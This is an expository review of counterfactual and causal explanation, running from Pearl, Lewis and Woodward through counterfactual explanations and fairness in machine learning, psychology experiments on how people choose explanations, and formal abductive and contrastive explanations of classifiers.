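- exam score = 0.7 × encouragement + 0.4 × homework + other influences on the score

Joe's encouragement was 0.5, his homework was 1 and his exam score was 1.5. Pearl's method takes three steps to find what he would have scored if he had done twice as much homework.

1. **Abduction.** Infer the background conditions from what happened. The other influences on Joe's homework must be 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The other influences on his score must be 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.75.
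2. **Action.** Remove the equation for homework and set homework to 2.
3. **Prediction.** Calculate the score from the remaining equation: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.75 = 1.90.

Removing the homework equation makes this an intervention. Joe's encouragement stays at 0.5 because homework does not affect it in this model. If his teachers had instead encouraged him until he did twice as much homework, his encouragement would have had to reach 2.5, and his score would have been 3.30. The abduction step makes the answer specific to Joe. For a student we know nothing about, the best forecast of the score with homework set to 2 would be 0.8, if encouragement and the other influences are zero on average.

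The same method handles Morgenbesser's coin. Abduction fixes the conditions that made the coin land heads, and the intervention changes only the bet. Since the bet does not influence the toss, the coin still lands heads and you win. But someone has to supply the equations, and a person who thinks that betting influences the toss will get a different answer. Philosophers also dispute whether the meaning of the equations itself depends on counterfactuals. If it does, the account runs into Goodman's circle again.

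Pearl's abduction has little in common with inference to the best explanation. The equations are already given, and only one pair of background values fits them and Joe's results, so the step is a deduction. When the evidence fits several sets of background values, Pearl uses Bayes' rule to give each a probability and carries them all forward to the prediction. He doesn't choose among them by simplicity or scope. The step also can't reveal that the equations are wrong. If homework made no difference to exam scores, the calculation would still give Joe a score of 1.90. Inference to the best explanation might be needed to choose between rival causal models.

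### Causes that make no difference

In 1973 Lewis used counterfactuals to analyse causation. In the simplest version, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. For example, Suzy throws a rock at a window, and the window shatters. If she had not thrown the rock, the window would not have shattered, so her throw caused the shattering. Billy is tying his shoes at the time, but the window would have shattered even if he hadn't been, so his shoe-tying was not a cause.

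Now suppose that Billy also throws a rock, just after Suzy and with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the window, and Billy's flies through the empty frame. Suzy's throw caused the shattering, but the window would have shattered without it. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause forestalls another that would have had the same effect. Hitchcock (2021) notes that we would still hold Suzy morally responsible and make her parents pay for a new window, even though Billy's rock would have broken it anyway.

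Lewis allowed a cause to work through a chain of events, each depending on the one before. Suppose Suzy throws a rock that shatters a window, and Billy would have thrown his if she hadn't. Once her rock is in the air, Billy won't throw, so the shattering depends on her rock's flight, which depends on her throw. This approach fails if Billy's rock is already on its way too, because the window would then shatter even if Suzy's rock vanished in mid-air. Later theories based on causal models handle this case by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the glass. With that fixed, the shattering does depend on Suzy's throw. Philosophers still disagree about which facts one may hold fixed.

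Pre-emption can also happen inside a computer. Suppose one program for the lender's rule checks for a guarantor first and approves the applicant if it finds one. Another program first checks the income and the repayment record, approves if both are good, and checks for a guarantor only if they are not. If an applicant has all three, the first program approves because of the guarantor, and the second because of the income and record. Changing any one of the three entries leaves the approval in place under either program. The two programs also give the same output for all eight kinds of applicant, so an engineer could tell them apart by looking at which entries each program reads, but not by changing inputs and comparing outputs.

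### Explanation as a set of answers

Even a genuine dependence may not be an explanation. For much of the twentieth century, many philosophers held that explaining an event means deriving it from general laws and particular facts. White and Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, repeat a well-known counterexample. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he avoids pregnancy. The derivation is valid, but the pills do not explain why he avoids pregnancy, because he would not have become pregnant without them either.

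James Woodward's 2003 theory excludes the pills as an explanation. On his view, we can use an explanation to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation needs the cause's actual value and a generalisation that relates changes in the cause to changes in the effect. The generalisation must correctly describe what would happen under at least one intervention that changes the effect. If Joe's equations are true, they meet this condition, because we can use them to calculate what he would have scored with any amount of homework.

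Woodward also holds that explaining an outcome always means explaining why it occurred instead of some alternative. Miller reviewed more than 250 papers on explanation and likewise concluded that people ask why one event happened rather than another. The alternative is called the foil, and people often leave it unspoken.

Peter Lipton made this more exact with his difference condition. An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q did not happen. His best-known example is paresis, a disease caused by untreated syphilis. If Jones had syphilis and Smith did not, this explains why Jones rather than Smith developed paresis, even though most people with untreated syphilis never develop it. It cannot explain why Jones developed paresis rather than someone else with untreated syphilis.

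The same refusal can therefore have several correct explanations. Suppose A asks why the lender refused her and not her colleague, who has a steady income, a clean record and no guarantor. The answer is that A has missed payments and her colleague has not. If she asks why it refused her and not her brother, whose income and record are like hers, the answer is that he has a guarantor and she does not. Her missed payments are then irrelevant. Such differences explain the contrast only if they are causes of the refusal. Another approved applicant has a guarantor but no steady income. A's steady income sets her apart from him, but it is not a cause of her refusal.

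### From the input to the output

Alan Hájek has argued that most everyday counterfactuals are false. Even "If I were in my office, I would breathe normally" may be false, because quantum mechanics allows a tiny chance that all the air would leave the room, so the speaker might not breathe normally. Many philosophers resist this conclusion. The problem doesn't arise for a classifier that always gives the same output for the same input, because running it on the altered input shows whether the counterfactual is true.

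Other models, including most chatbots, produce their outputs partly at random. A rerun of such a model shows what would have happened on the original occasion only if it reuses the same random draws. The introductory essay *What is a counterfactual?* raises the same issue about a dice game, where one has to know whether a replay would involve "the same" roll or a different one.

A true counterfactual of this kind may still not explain the output. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the main counterfactual algorithms and concluded that they provide spurious correlations instead of causes and effects, because they are not based on a formal theory of causation.

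Baron (2023) responds in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* by applying Woodward's definition of a cause to the model itself. Changing some features while holding the others fixed is an intervention on the model's input. If the output changes, those features, alone or together, were a cause of the original output. Baron concludes that counterfactual explanations always contain some genuine causal information. This seems right for the model, and it is compatible with Chou and colleagues' warning if they mean causes in the world.

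A computer that runs a model is a physical system, and changing what someone types into it changes what it does. One could object that the model itself is a mathematical function, and functions do not cause their values. Baron accepts that some dependence is not causal. For example, if 13 had not been prime, it would have had other factors, but its being prime does not cause it to lack them. Baron and others have argued, however, that counterfactuals can support explanations in mathematics too, so the input may explain the output even if it does not cause it.

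Baron's second conclusion is that methods that return only the closest changes can leave out causes. He imagines Alex, a loan applicant who suspects that a bank's model refused him because of his race. If the bank defines distance so that a change of race always counts as larger than any other change, race will never appear in the explanation, even if changing it would have got him the loan. The explanation Alex receives is true, but it omits the fact he would need to contest the decision.

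As a remedy, Baron proposes testing every feature and every group of features, and giving people a searchable list of all the causes alongside more practical counterfactuals. Twenty features already form more than a million groups, and Baron admits that nobody has shown the computation is feasible.

His definition of a "part of a cause" also needs tightening. He counts a feature as part of a cause if changing it alone would not change the output but changing it together with others would. A's steady income passes this test because the lender would approve her if she lost her income and gained a guarantor, even though the guarantor alone would have been enough. Requiring that no smaller set of those changes be enough sensibly excludes her income. It still includes B's lack of a steady income, because he would have been approved with both a steady income and a clean record, but not with only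 one of them.

White and Garcez object that a counterfactual explains little even when it identifies a cause. In their example, Mr Jones earns $32,000, and a bank tells him that it would have approved his loan if he had earned $35,000. He doesn't learn whether a rise has no effect on the model's output until his income reaches $35,000, or whether $34,000 would be enough if he also got an MBA. They argue that a satisfactory explanation must include an equation that shows how the features combine, as Woodward's theory requires, and that physicists would not settle for a list of instances.

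White and Garcez's method, CLEAR, fits an equation to a model's behaviour around one instance. In their example, changing a person's entry to "married" changes a neural network's output to 0.57, whereas the equation estimates 0.61. The equation is slightly wrong about this case, where the counterfactual is exact, but it also covers many cases that the counterfactual does not. White and Garcez concede that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who might do better with a simple chart and a few counterfactuals. Their argument shows that a counterfactual is an incomplete explanation, but an incomplete explanation may still answer the question someone asked.

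A counterfactual can show that some change to a feature would alter the output without showing that the feature's actual value was necessary for it. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a classifier that suggests an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, it suggests the cinema for a friend who likes climbing. If she had preferred skiing, it would have suggested the mountains. But the claim "if she had not preferred climbing, the suggestion would have been different" is false, because the classifier would still have suggested the cinema if she had preferred reading. Her taste for climbing is a cause by Woodward's test, which requires only that some change would alter the output, but it was not necessary for the suggestion. Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can find a necessary reason of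 this kind for every instance, and they report that nearly all existing methods look only for some change that alters the output.

### Counterfactuals about race and sex

It is sometimes unclear what a change to the input represents. In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) discuss Nora, whose mortgage application an algorithm has rejected. She might learn that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000 instead of $40,000, and that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. The statements have the same form, but the second requires someone to imagine Nora with a different race and decide how much of her life would have been different as a result.

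*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner et al., 2017) defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different demographic group. The paper evaluates this counterfactual with Pearl's three steps, so changing a person's race also changes whatever race influences in the causal model. The result can be very different from changing only the race entered on a form. Suppose a law school admits everyone who scores at least 158 on a test, and rejects an applicant who scored 156. The school doesn't consider race, so changing it on his form wouldn't affect the decision. But if the causal model implies that unequal schooling because of his race lowered his score by four points, then he would have scored 160 and been admitted had he been of a different race, and the decision counts as unfair.

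Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that it makes sense to suppose that someone's race were different but the rest of her were the same. Some philosophers deny that races exist, in which case there is nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that race is a product of history and unequal power. On that view, someone's race is closely connected to how others have treated her and her family, and it is hard to see what changing only her race would mean. Kasirzadeh and Smart suggest that a modeller could change race so neatly only if it were a biological trait, a view they reject as scientifically outdated. They think similar arguments apply to gender.

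They also return to the problem of similarity. There are many worlds in which Nora is not Latina, and people with different social experience may disagree about which are closest to the actual one. A causal model doesn't remove the disagreement, because someone still has to decide what race influences. In the law school example, the finding of unfairness depends entirely on the four points.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that race can be a cause because researchers can intervene on some aspect of it, such as how others perceive it. For instance, an experimenter can send employers identical résumés under different names. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that there is no agreed account of what people perceive as race either. This seems too strong as an objection to the experiment. If employers respond differently to the two names, the experimenter knows what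 she changed and what difference it made, even without an agreed account of race. But she has learned only how a name affects employers, not how an applicant's life would have gone if the applicant had been born into another group.

The same is true of an entry on a form. If changing only "Latina" to "white" in Nora's application changes the output, the model treats otherwise identical applications differently by race. She could contest the decision on that ground without a theory of what race is. If the output stays the same, she still cannot conclude that her race made no difference. The model may rely on her postcode, and she may live where she does partly because of how landlords and lenders have treated Latino families.

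## How do people choose explanations and imagine alternatives?

Philosophers ask whether people should prefer simple explanations and which counterfactuals are true. Psychologists study which explanations people actually accept, and which facts behind an event they imagine being different. Most of their experiments concern ordinary matters such as illnesses, accidents and games.

### One disease or two

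In a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, people considered two explanations for why a woman named Cheryl was tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. Either she was pregnant, or she had mononucleosis and a virus and had stopped exercising. People much preferred the pregnancy. Lombrozo (2007) points out in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* that they may have chosen it because it was more probable, rather than because it was simpler. If the four conditions are about equally common, three of them together are less likely than one alone.

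Lombrozo avoided the problem by inventing diseases, so that she could decide how common each one was. Her participants, all students, played a doctor on the planet Zorg whose alien patient has sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease causes both symptoms, and two others cause one each. When Lombrozo gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96 per cent of participants chose the disease that causes both symptoms as the most satisfying explanation.

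In her second experiment, Lombrozo told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, 610 had one of the other diseases and 620 had the other. If those two diseases occur independently, about 504 aliens have both, so the two-disease explanation is ten times as probable. This was the only version in which most students chose two diseases, and 39 per cent still chose the single disease. Lombrozo tested no odds between three to one and ten to one, so the point at which most students switch to two diseases could be anywhere in that range.

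The students took the numbers into account. As a group, they chose much as if they were applying Bayes' rule with a prior of 79 per cent for the simple explanation, making it about four times as probable as the complex one at the outset. For example, when two diseases were twice as probable as one, combining those odds with the four-to-one prior favours the single disease by two to one, and 67 per cent of students chose it. The prior describes the group, since each student made only one choice. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain the result. On a separate question, 69 per cent of the students correctly worked out the probability of two things occurring together, and these students were not significantly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases.

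A third experiment, with 108 students, replaced the written numbers with pictures of aliens testing positive or negative. Afterwards the students estimated how common each disease was. The disease that causes both symptoms affected about 7 per cent of the aliens. When having two diseases was ten times as probable as having this one, students who had chosen the single disease put its frequency at 29 per cent on average, and the others put it at 10 per cent. There was a smaller gap in the same direction when having two diseases was twice as probable. Lombrozo's 2016 review, *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference*, reports that the overestimate was larger when people chose an explanation before the memory test than when they chose afterwards. Accepting an explanation therefore seems to have distorted their memory of the evidence, rather than a faulty memory leading them to choose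 the explanation.

In the fourth experiment, 50 aliens had the single disease, and the preference for that explanation almost disappeared when Lombrozo told students that about 73 had both of the others. Only 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of those who had to work out the 73 for themselves. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a much weaker effect, and 46 per cent still chose the single disease. People seem to rely on simplicity when they cannot easily tell how probable each explanation is.

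### What counts as simple

People judge an explanation's simplicity partly by how many of its causes are left unexplained. Suppose a patient has lost weight and feels exhausted. One explanation is that she has two unrelated problems, a poor appetite and insomnia. Another is that depression caused both the poor appetite and the insomnia. The second explanation cites three causes instead of two, but leaves only the depression unexplained. In experiments with this structure, described in Lombrozo's review, people favoured the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, even if it involved more causes in total.

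People do not always prefer simple explanations. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, argue that people use two opposing rules of thumb, treating simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence closely. Which rule dominates depends on the subject. People preferred simple explanations more strongly for physical systems than for social ones, and more strongly when causes always produce their effects than when chance plays a part. The difference between physical and social systems makes sense if people's behaviour usually has more causes than a machine's.

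Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, could not confirm the claim about fit. They asked 233 people how likely Treda's symptoms would be if each explanation were true. The average answer was 81 per cent for one disease and 66 per cent for two, so people thought the simple explanation fitted better. In a follow-up study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both their own result and the opposite one, and traced the difference to what the two sets of stories implied about whether the causes were independent.

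They also found that simplicity affects both how probable and how satisfying an explanation seems. Even after they allowed for each person's own priors and likelihoods, the simple explanation scored about 27 points higher on a 100-point scale for both ratings. When another 233 people received the priors and likelihoods as numbers, simplicity had less influence on how probable an explanation seemed, but about as much as before on how satisfying it was.

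Statistics sometimes make no difference to how good an explanation seems. In *Explanatory Value and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Colombo, Bucher and colleagues (2015) showed 237 people reports of invented studies. One report said that 48 per cent of heavy coffee drinkers had high blood pressure, compared with 13 per cent of other people. Others gave a much smaller difference, such as 25 per cent against 22. The size of the difference had no reliable effect on people's ratings. People gave higher ratings to hypotheses that were already believable, such as that coffee raises blood pressure, than to ones that weren't, such as that pizza prevents flu. They also gave higher ratings to reports that used the word "causes" instead of "is associated with".

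In a second study, 671 students judged explanations of a single event, such as drawing a white ball from one of two urns. This time the statistics strongly affected how good an explanation seemed. This may be because the students had exactly two explanations to compare, whereas readers of the coffee report could think of many others. But the first study also concerned general claims rather than a single event, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

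### Changing one's mind about an urn

A good story can make a claim seem more probable than the evidence warrants. Lombrozo recalls an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people how likely the United States was to break off relations with the Soviet Union. People gave a higher probability when the question asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the break alone. Similarly, Pennington and Hastie found that mock jurors were more inclined to convict when the order of the evidence made it easy to construct a story of the crime.

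An urn allows a more exact test, because the correct probabilities are known. Jonah Schupbach showed 26 people two urns: urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. He tossed a coin to choose an urn without revealing which, and drew ten balls one at a time without putting them back. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn would explain the draws so far, and said how likely it was that he had chosen urn A. If the first ball is black, for example, Bayes' rule raises the probability of urn A from 50 to 67 per cent.

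Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, report that a statistical model using only the correct probabilities accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in these answers. Adding the ratings of the two explanations raised this to 90 per cent. If people had followed Bayes' rule, the ratings would not have improved the model's predictions.

The result is good evidence that people depart from Bayes' rule, but weaker evidence that explanation is the reason. Someone who leaned towards urn A for any reason would probably also rate it the better explanation. Douven and Schupbach partly met this objection by replacing the ratings with scores for explanatory power calculated from the probabilities. These scores also improved the predictions, though by less than the ratings did. But the scores and the correct answer come from the same probabilities, so the improvement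 could simply mean that people's confidence does not rise linearly with the correct answer.

In a later analysis of the same data, Douven found that participants who gave more weight to explanation tended to have more accurate beliefs. The analysis compared participants with each other, and none of them followed Bayes' rule exactly. It doesn't show that these participants did better than Bayes' rule, which has the best expected accuracy by the standard measures when the contents of both urns are known.

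### What people mentally undo

There are usually many ways in which an event could have turned out differently, but people imagine very few of them. A student who has failed an exam might think "if only I hadn't spent so much time with my friends", and is unlikely to think "if only the university had never opened". Kahneman and Tversky studied these thoughts in 1982, in work on what they called the simulation heuristic. They and later researchers found that different people tend to change the same things, which Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, calls the "fault-lines" of the imagination:

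- People change exceptional events to make them normal. If someone has an accident after taking an unusual route home, they imagine the usual route.
- They change events within someone's control more than events outside it.
- They often change actions more than failures to act. They expect a woman who lost money by switching her shares to another company to feel more regret than one who lost money by keeping hers.
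- They change the more recent of several unrelated events. If two players win only when their coins match, and the first coin lands heads and the second tails, people tend to imagine the second landing heads. Where each event causes the next, however, they tend to change the first.

Byrne explains these tendencies by mutability, meaning how easily people can think of an alternative to an event. For example, they can easily imagine that someone had taken their usual route or chosen an option they turned down.

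One experiment on controllability involves a woman who can win chocolates by doing a multiplication in her head within 30 seconds. She has to choose between two sealed envelopes, one containing an easy problem such as 7 × 3 and the other a hard one such as 67 × 83. She picks the envelope with the hard problem and fails. Participants then imagined how she might think things could have turned out differently. Most changed her choice of envelope, and few changed the time limit or the lack of pen and paper.

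She controlled which envelope she chose, but because they were sealed, she could not know which was better. "Choose the other envelope" would be useless advice for her next attempt, whereas practising mental arithmetic might help. So although people prefer to imagine changing controllable events, the change they imagine may be one that nobody could have known to make. The participants were also thinking about someone else, and a person who had just failed the sum herself might have dwelt on how hard it was.

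### "Because" and "if only"

Imagining an alternative can affect what people regard as a cause. Byrne describes a story about a runner who takes a legal painkiller for a sore ankle, suffers fatigue as a side effect and narrowly loses her race. People blamed the painkiller more if they knew that one without side effects had been available. They blamed it less if the only alternative would have had the same side effects. This fits Lewis's counterfactual analysis of causation.

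People often name different events when asked what caused an outcome and when asked how it could have been different. In one story, a man drives home from work by an unusual route, and a drunk driver swerves into him. Most people say that the drunk driver caused the crash, but that it would not have happened if the man had taken his usual route.

In 2025, Deighan and Byrne found a similar difference with the envelopes. They asked participants to complete the best explanation the woman could give for what happened. When the explanation began "it wouldn't have happened if", participants mentioned her choice of envelope more often than things she could not control, such as the 30 seconds or having no pen and paper. When it began "it happened because", they mentioned those things as often as her choice.

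Some philosophers conclude that there are two kinds of cause, one that people identify by asking what would have made a difference and another that they identify by noticing a physical process, such as one car hitting another. Byrne thinks a single process can account for both answers. The crash would not have happened without the drunk driver, and it would not have happened on the usual route, so both the driver and the change of route pass the counterfactual test. People look for a strong cause that regularly goes with such outcomes, as drunk driving goes with crashes, when they say why something happened, and for whatever is easiest to imagine being different when they say how it could have been avoided. This account seems simpler, and it also explains the example of the sum, where no physical process separates the choice of envelope from the time limit.

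People also think of causal explanations more readily than counterfactual ones. When people wrote diary entries about invented events, they produced far more sentences like "I didn't make new friends because I didn't go to the party" than sentences like "I would have made new friends if I had gone".

### Two possibilities at once

According to Byrne's theory, people who hear a counterfactual think of two possibilities from the start, and keep track of which one is imagined and which one they take to be the facts. When they hear "if there had been roses in the shop, there would have been lilies", they imagine a shop with roses and lilies, and take the facts to be a shop with neither. When they hear the factual sentence "if there are roses, there are lilies", they think at first only of the shop with both flowers.

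Orenes and colleagues tested this by recording where people looked on a screen while they listened to a story about a flower shop. The screen showed four pictures: roses and lilies, carnations and poppies, and each of these pairs crossed out. When people heard "if there had been roses", they tended to look at the roses and lilies. When they heard "there would have been lilies", their eyes moved within a few hundred milliseconds to the crossed-out roses and lilies, then went back and forth between the two pictures. People who heard the factual sentence tended to look only at the roses and lilies that weren't crossed out.

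The theory also predicts which conclusions people will draw. Suppose someone hears "if Abi had pressed the button, the machine would have stopped", and then learns that the machine did not stop. It follows that Abi did not press the button, an inference called modus tollens. People make this inference much more often from the counterfactual than from "if Abi pressed the button, the machine stopped". According to Byrne, this is because the counterfactual has already made them think of the case where Abi did not press the button and the machine did not stop.

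The two main kinds of rival theory are rule-based and probabilistic. Rule-based theories hold that people apply the rules of formal logic to the form of a sentence. Probabilistic theories hold that people suppose the "if" part is true and estimate how probable the "then" part would be. Some probabilistic theories add a causal model and an intervention, much as Pearl does. Byrne argues that neither kind easily explains why people make the button inference more often from the counterfactual. Rule-based theories also have trouble explaining why people resist some logically valid inferences. For example, suppose people hear that if Bill is in Brazil then he is not in Rio, and then learn that he is in Rio. They resist the valid conclusion that he is not in Brazil because they know that Rio is in Brazil.

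Defenders of the rival theories could reply that the words "had pressed" already suggest that Abi did not press the button. Someone who picked up this hint could reach the right conclusion by any method. The eye movements are good evidence that people quickly think of both possibilities, but weaker evidence about whether they represent these as pictures of situations, sentences or probabilities.

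### Choosing an explanation for someone else

Anyone who chooses which explanation to give can expect people to accept a simple one too easily. Suppose the hospital's classifier makes errors only when scanner marks and an unusual tissue texture occur together. Staff who hear only about the marks will probably be satisfied, and may come to believe that the marks are more common than they are. Lombrozo's fourth experiment suggests that it would help to state how probable each complete explanation is. Staff given only the separate frequencies of marks and unusual textures would have to combine them, which Lombrozo's student participants often failed to do.

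The explanation people want also depends on how the question is worded. An applicant who asks why the lender refused him may want the strongest cause, while one who asks what would have got him approved may expect something he could have controlled. An algorithm that returns the smallest change to the input accounts for neither preference unless its designers build it in.

If Byrne's theory is right, a true counterfactual may also mislead people by bringing only some possibilities to mind. Suppose the lender tells B that it would have approved his loan if he had had a guarantor. He will readily imagine getting the loan with a guarantor and being refused without one. He is less likely to think of applicants who get the loan without a guarantor because they have a steady income and a clean repayment record, so he could easily conclude that the lender always requires a guarantor.

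## How are the features that guarantee a prediction found?

The lender could show B every minimal set of his entries that forces a refusal, so that he doesn't conclude that the lender always requires a guarantor. Each of these sets is a formal abductive explanation (AXp). The lender could also show him every contrastive explanation (CXp), a minimal set of entries that would change the output if they took certain new values and his other entries stayed the same.

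In logical notation, let κ be the model, v the feature values of the instance and c its output, so that κ(v) = c. A set of features X guarantees the output if:

∀x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in X) → κ(x) = c

In words, every possible input that matches the instance on the features in X gets the same output. An AXp is a set X that meets this condition and would fail it if it lost any feature. A set of features Y can change the output if:

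∃x: (xᵢ = vᵢ for every i not in Y) and κ(x) ≠ c

A CXp is a set of features Y for which at least one input that differs from the instance only on features in Y gets a different output. If any feature were removed from Y, there would be no such input.

The lender's table has only eight rows, so we can find all the explanations by hand:

| Applicant | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| A | {record, guarantor} | {record}, {guarantor} |
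| B | {income, guarantor}, {record, guarantor} | {guarantor}, {income, record} |

A's steady income appears in none of her explanations, so by these definitions it is irrelevant to her refusal. Without a clean record or a guarantor, she would be refused whatever her income.

Any change of output counts for a CXp, so when a model has more than two classes, the CXp may not address the alternative someone has in mind. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) defines a version in which the person asking names the alternative. The answer pairs a reason for the actual class with a closely matching reason for the named one.

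### Does a guarantee count as abduction?

In logic, an abductive explanation is a set of hypotheses that is consistent with a theory and, together with it, entails an observation. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) shows that the AXp is a special case. Its hypotheses are feature values of the instance, which are always consistent with the model because they are all true of the instance. That leaves only the entailment condition, and the AXps are the minimal sets of feature values that meet it.

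Their argument answers Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), who had complained in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* that the term "abduction" is misused. They pointed out that logical abduction can use any hypothesis, such as "the patient is over 50", whereas an AXp can use only the exact values in one sample. But an AXp is still a special case of logical abduction, so the name is defensible. It is misleading mainly because computing an AXp involves no guessing.

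Because an AXp fixes features at exact values, one that includes a patient's cholesterol level of 243 guarantees the prediction only for people with exactly that level. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces single values with sets. Labbaf and colleagues go further and allow conditions that relate several features, such as age and cholesterol. They tested this on a small neural network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. The average AXp fixed about eight features at exact values. Their explanations fixed none, but needed 51 inequalities on average. Reducing these to about four took 17 seconds per patient, compared with 0.04 seconds for the long version.

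### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard method for finding an AXp, which Ignatiev and colleagues applied to machine learning in 2018, is to delete features one by one:

1. Hold every feature at its value in the instance.
2. Free one feature, and ask a solver whether any input that matches the instance on the features still held gets a different output.
3. If there is such an input, hold the feature again. If there is none, leave it free.
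4. Do the same for each of the other features, then stop.

Suppose we free A's income first. The lender refuses everyone who has neither a clean record nor a guarantor, so income stays free. If we then free her record, the solver finds an applicant with a steady income and a clean record. The lender approves that applicant, so we hold the record again. Freeing the guarantor also allows an approval, so we hold that again too. The features still held are {record, guarantor}.

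One pass is enough because if freeing a feature allowed a different output while more features were fixed, it will still do so when fewer are. To find a CXp, we can reverse the process, starting with every feature free and fixing each one in turn unless that would prevent the output from changing.

The order in which we free features affects which AXp we find. For B, freeing income first leads to {record, guarantor}, and freeing his record first leads to {income, guarantor}. We also can't test each feature separately and then free all those that passed. Either B's income or his record can be freed alone, but if both are free, the lender might approve him.

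In the 2018 experiments, the explanation for an image depended heavily on the order in which the program removed pixels. When it started at the top left of a handwritten digit, the explanation consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom. Removing the pixels furthest from the centre first gave an explanation nearer the middle. Both explanations are correct, but Ignatiev and colleagues admitted that the first gives no reasonable hint of why the network recognised the digit.

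### Translating a model for the solver

The solver needs the model as a set of constraints. For a decision tree, each branch becomes a rule. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, use a tree that predicts whether someone will read or skip a text:

- If it is long, skip.
- If it is short and starts a new thread, read.
- If it is short and follows up an old thread, read if the author is known and skip otherwise.

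Suppose the tree predicts "skip" for a long text by a known author that starts a new thread. The solver searches for a case that satisfies the tree's rules with the length still "long" but the prediction "read". No such case exists, so {length} is an abductive explanation (AXp).

Neural networks are harder to translate because their neurons are not linear. A common type of neuron, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. In an example from the 2018 paper, the sum is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. The encoding sets this sum equal to y − s, where y is the neuron's output and neither y nor s can be negative. It also adds a switch z, which forces y to be zero when z = 1 and s to be zero when z = 0. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the sum is −2. The only solution is y = 0 and s = 2, so the neuron correctly outputs zero. Without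 the switch, y = 5 and s = 7 would also fit.

The encoding is linear apart from the switches, so standard optimisation software can handle it. But each switch has two settings, so even 20 neurons allow more than a million combinations. Solvers can often rule out most of these. *Slice and Explain* (2026) notes that bounds on neurons' values speed up the search.

### Why AXps and CXps determine each other

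Each of B's AXps shares a feature with each of his CXps. For example, {income, guarantor} shares guarantor with {guarantor} and income with {income, record}. A set that shares at least one feature with every set in a collection is a hitting set of that collection. It is minimal if removing any of its features would stop it from being a hitting set.

The 2020 paper proved that an instance's AXps are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its CXps, and vice versa. The proof relied on Raymond Reiter's results from the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) proved a version of the duality directly. B's case is enough to follow the reasoning.

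A set X of B's entries guarantees the refusal exactly when it hits every CXp, meaning that it contains at least one entry from each. If X misses a CXp, as {guarantor} misses {income, record}, then changing the entries in that CXp can get B approved while those in X stay the same, so X doesn't guarantee the refusal. Conversely, if X doesn't guarantee the refusal, some approved applicant matches B on every entry in X. Changing the entries on which they differ is enough to change the output, so those entries include a CXp, and X misses it. The AXps are therefore the minimal sets that hit every CXp.

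The other half of the proof uses a similar argument to show that changing the entries in a set Y can alter the output exactly when Y contains an entry from every AXp. If Y contains no entry from some AXp, changing only the entries in Y leaves that AXp in place, and the lender still refuses. Conversely, if changing the entries in Y cannot alter the output, the entries outside Y guarantee the refusal, so they include an AXp that has no entry in Y.

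It follows that a feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp. Researchers call such a feature relevant.

The duality also gives a way to find a smallest AXp, since this is a smallest hitting set of the CXps. The program doesn't need all the CXps in advance. For B, it can start by testing the empty set. Suppose the solver returns an approved applicant who differs from B only in having a guarantor. The AXp must then include the guarantor, so the program tests {guarantor}. The solver now returns an approved applicant with no guarantor but a steady income and a clean record, so the AXp must also include income or record. The program tests {income, guarantor} and stops because this set guarantees the refusal. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that working through contrastive examples in this way is often more efficient than searching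 for a smallest explanation directly.

### How hard it is, and for which models

To check whether a set of features guarantees a decision tree's output, one can follow every branch compatible with those features' values and see whether they all end in that output. This is fast, so finding one AXp is fast too. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that all CXps can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Finding all AXps can take more than polynomial time. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) describes polynomial-time methods for models written out as tables, but a table for 30 yes-or-no features would have more than a billion rows.

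Finding even one AXp is computationally hard for random forests, which combine many trees, and for neural networks. The deletion method makes only one solver call per feature, but each call may take exponential time in the worst case. Finding a smallest AXp is harder still, because the program has to search through sets of features and, for each set, search through inputs. This problem is at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above the problems these solvers usually handle.

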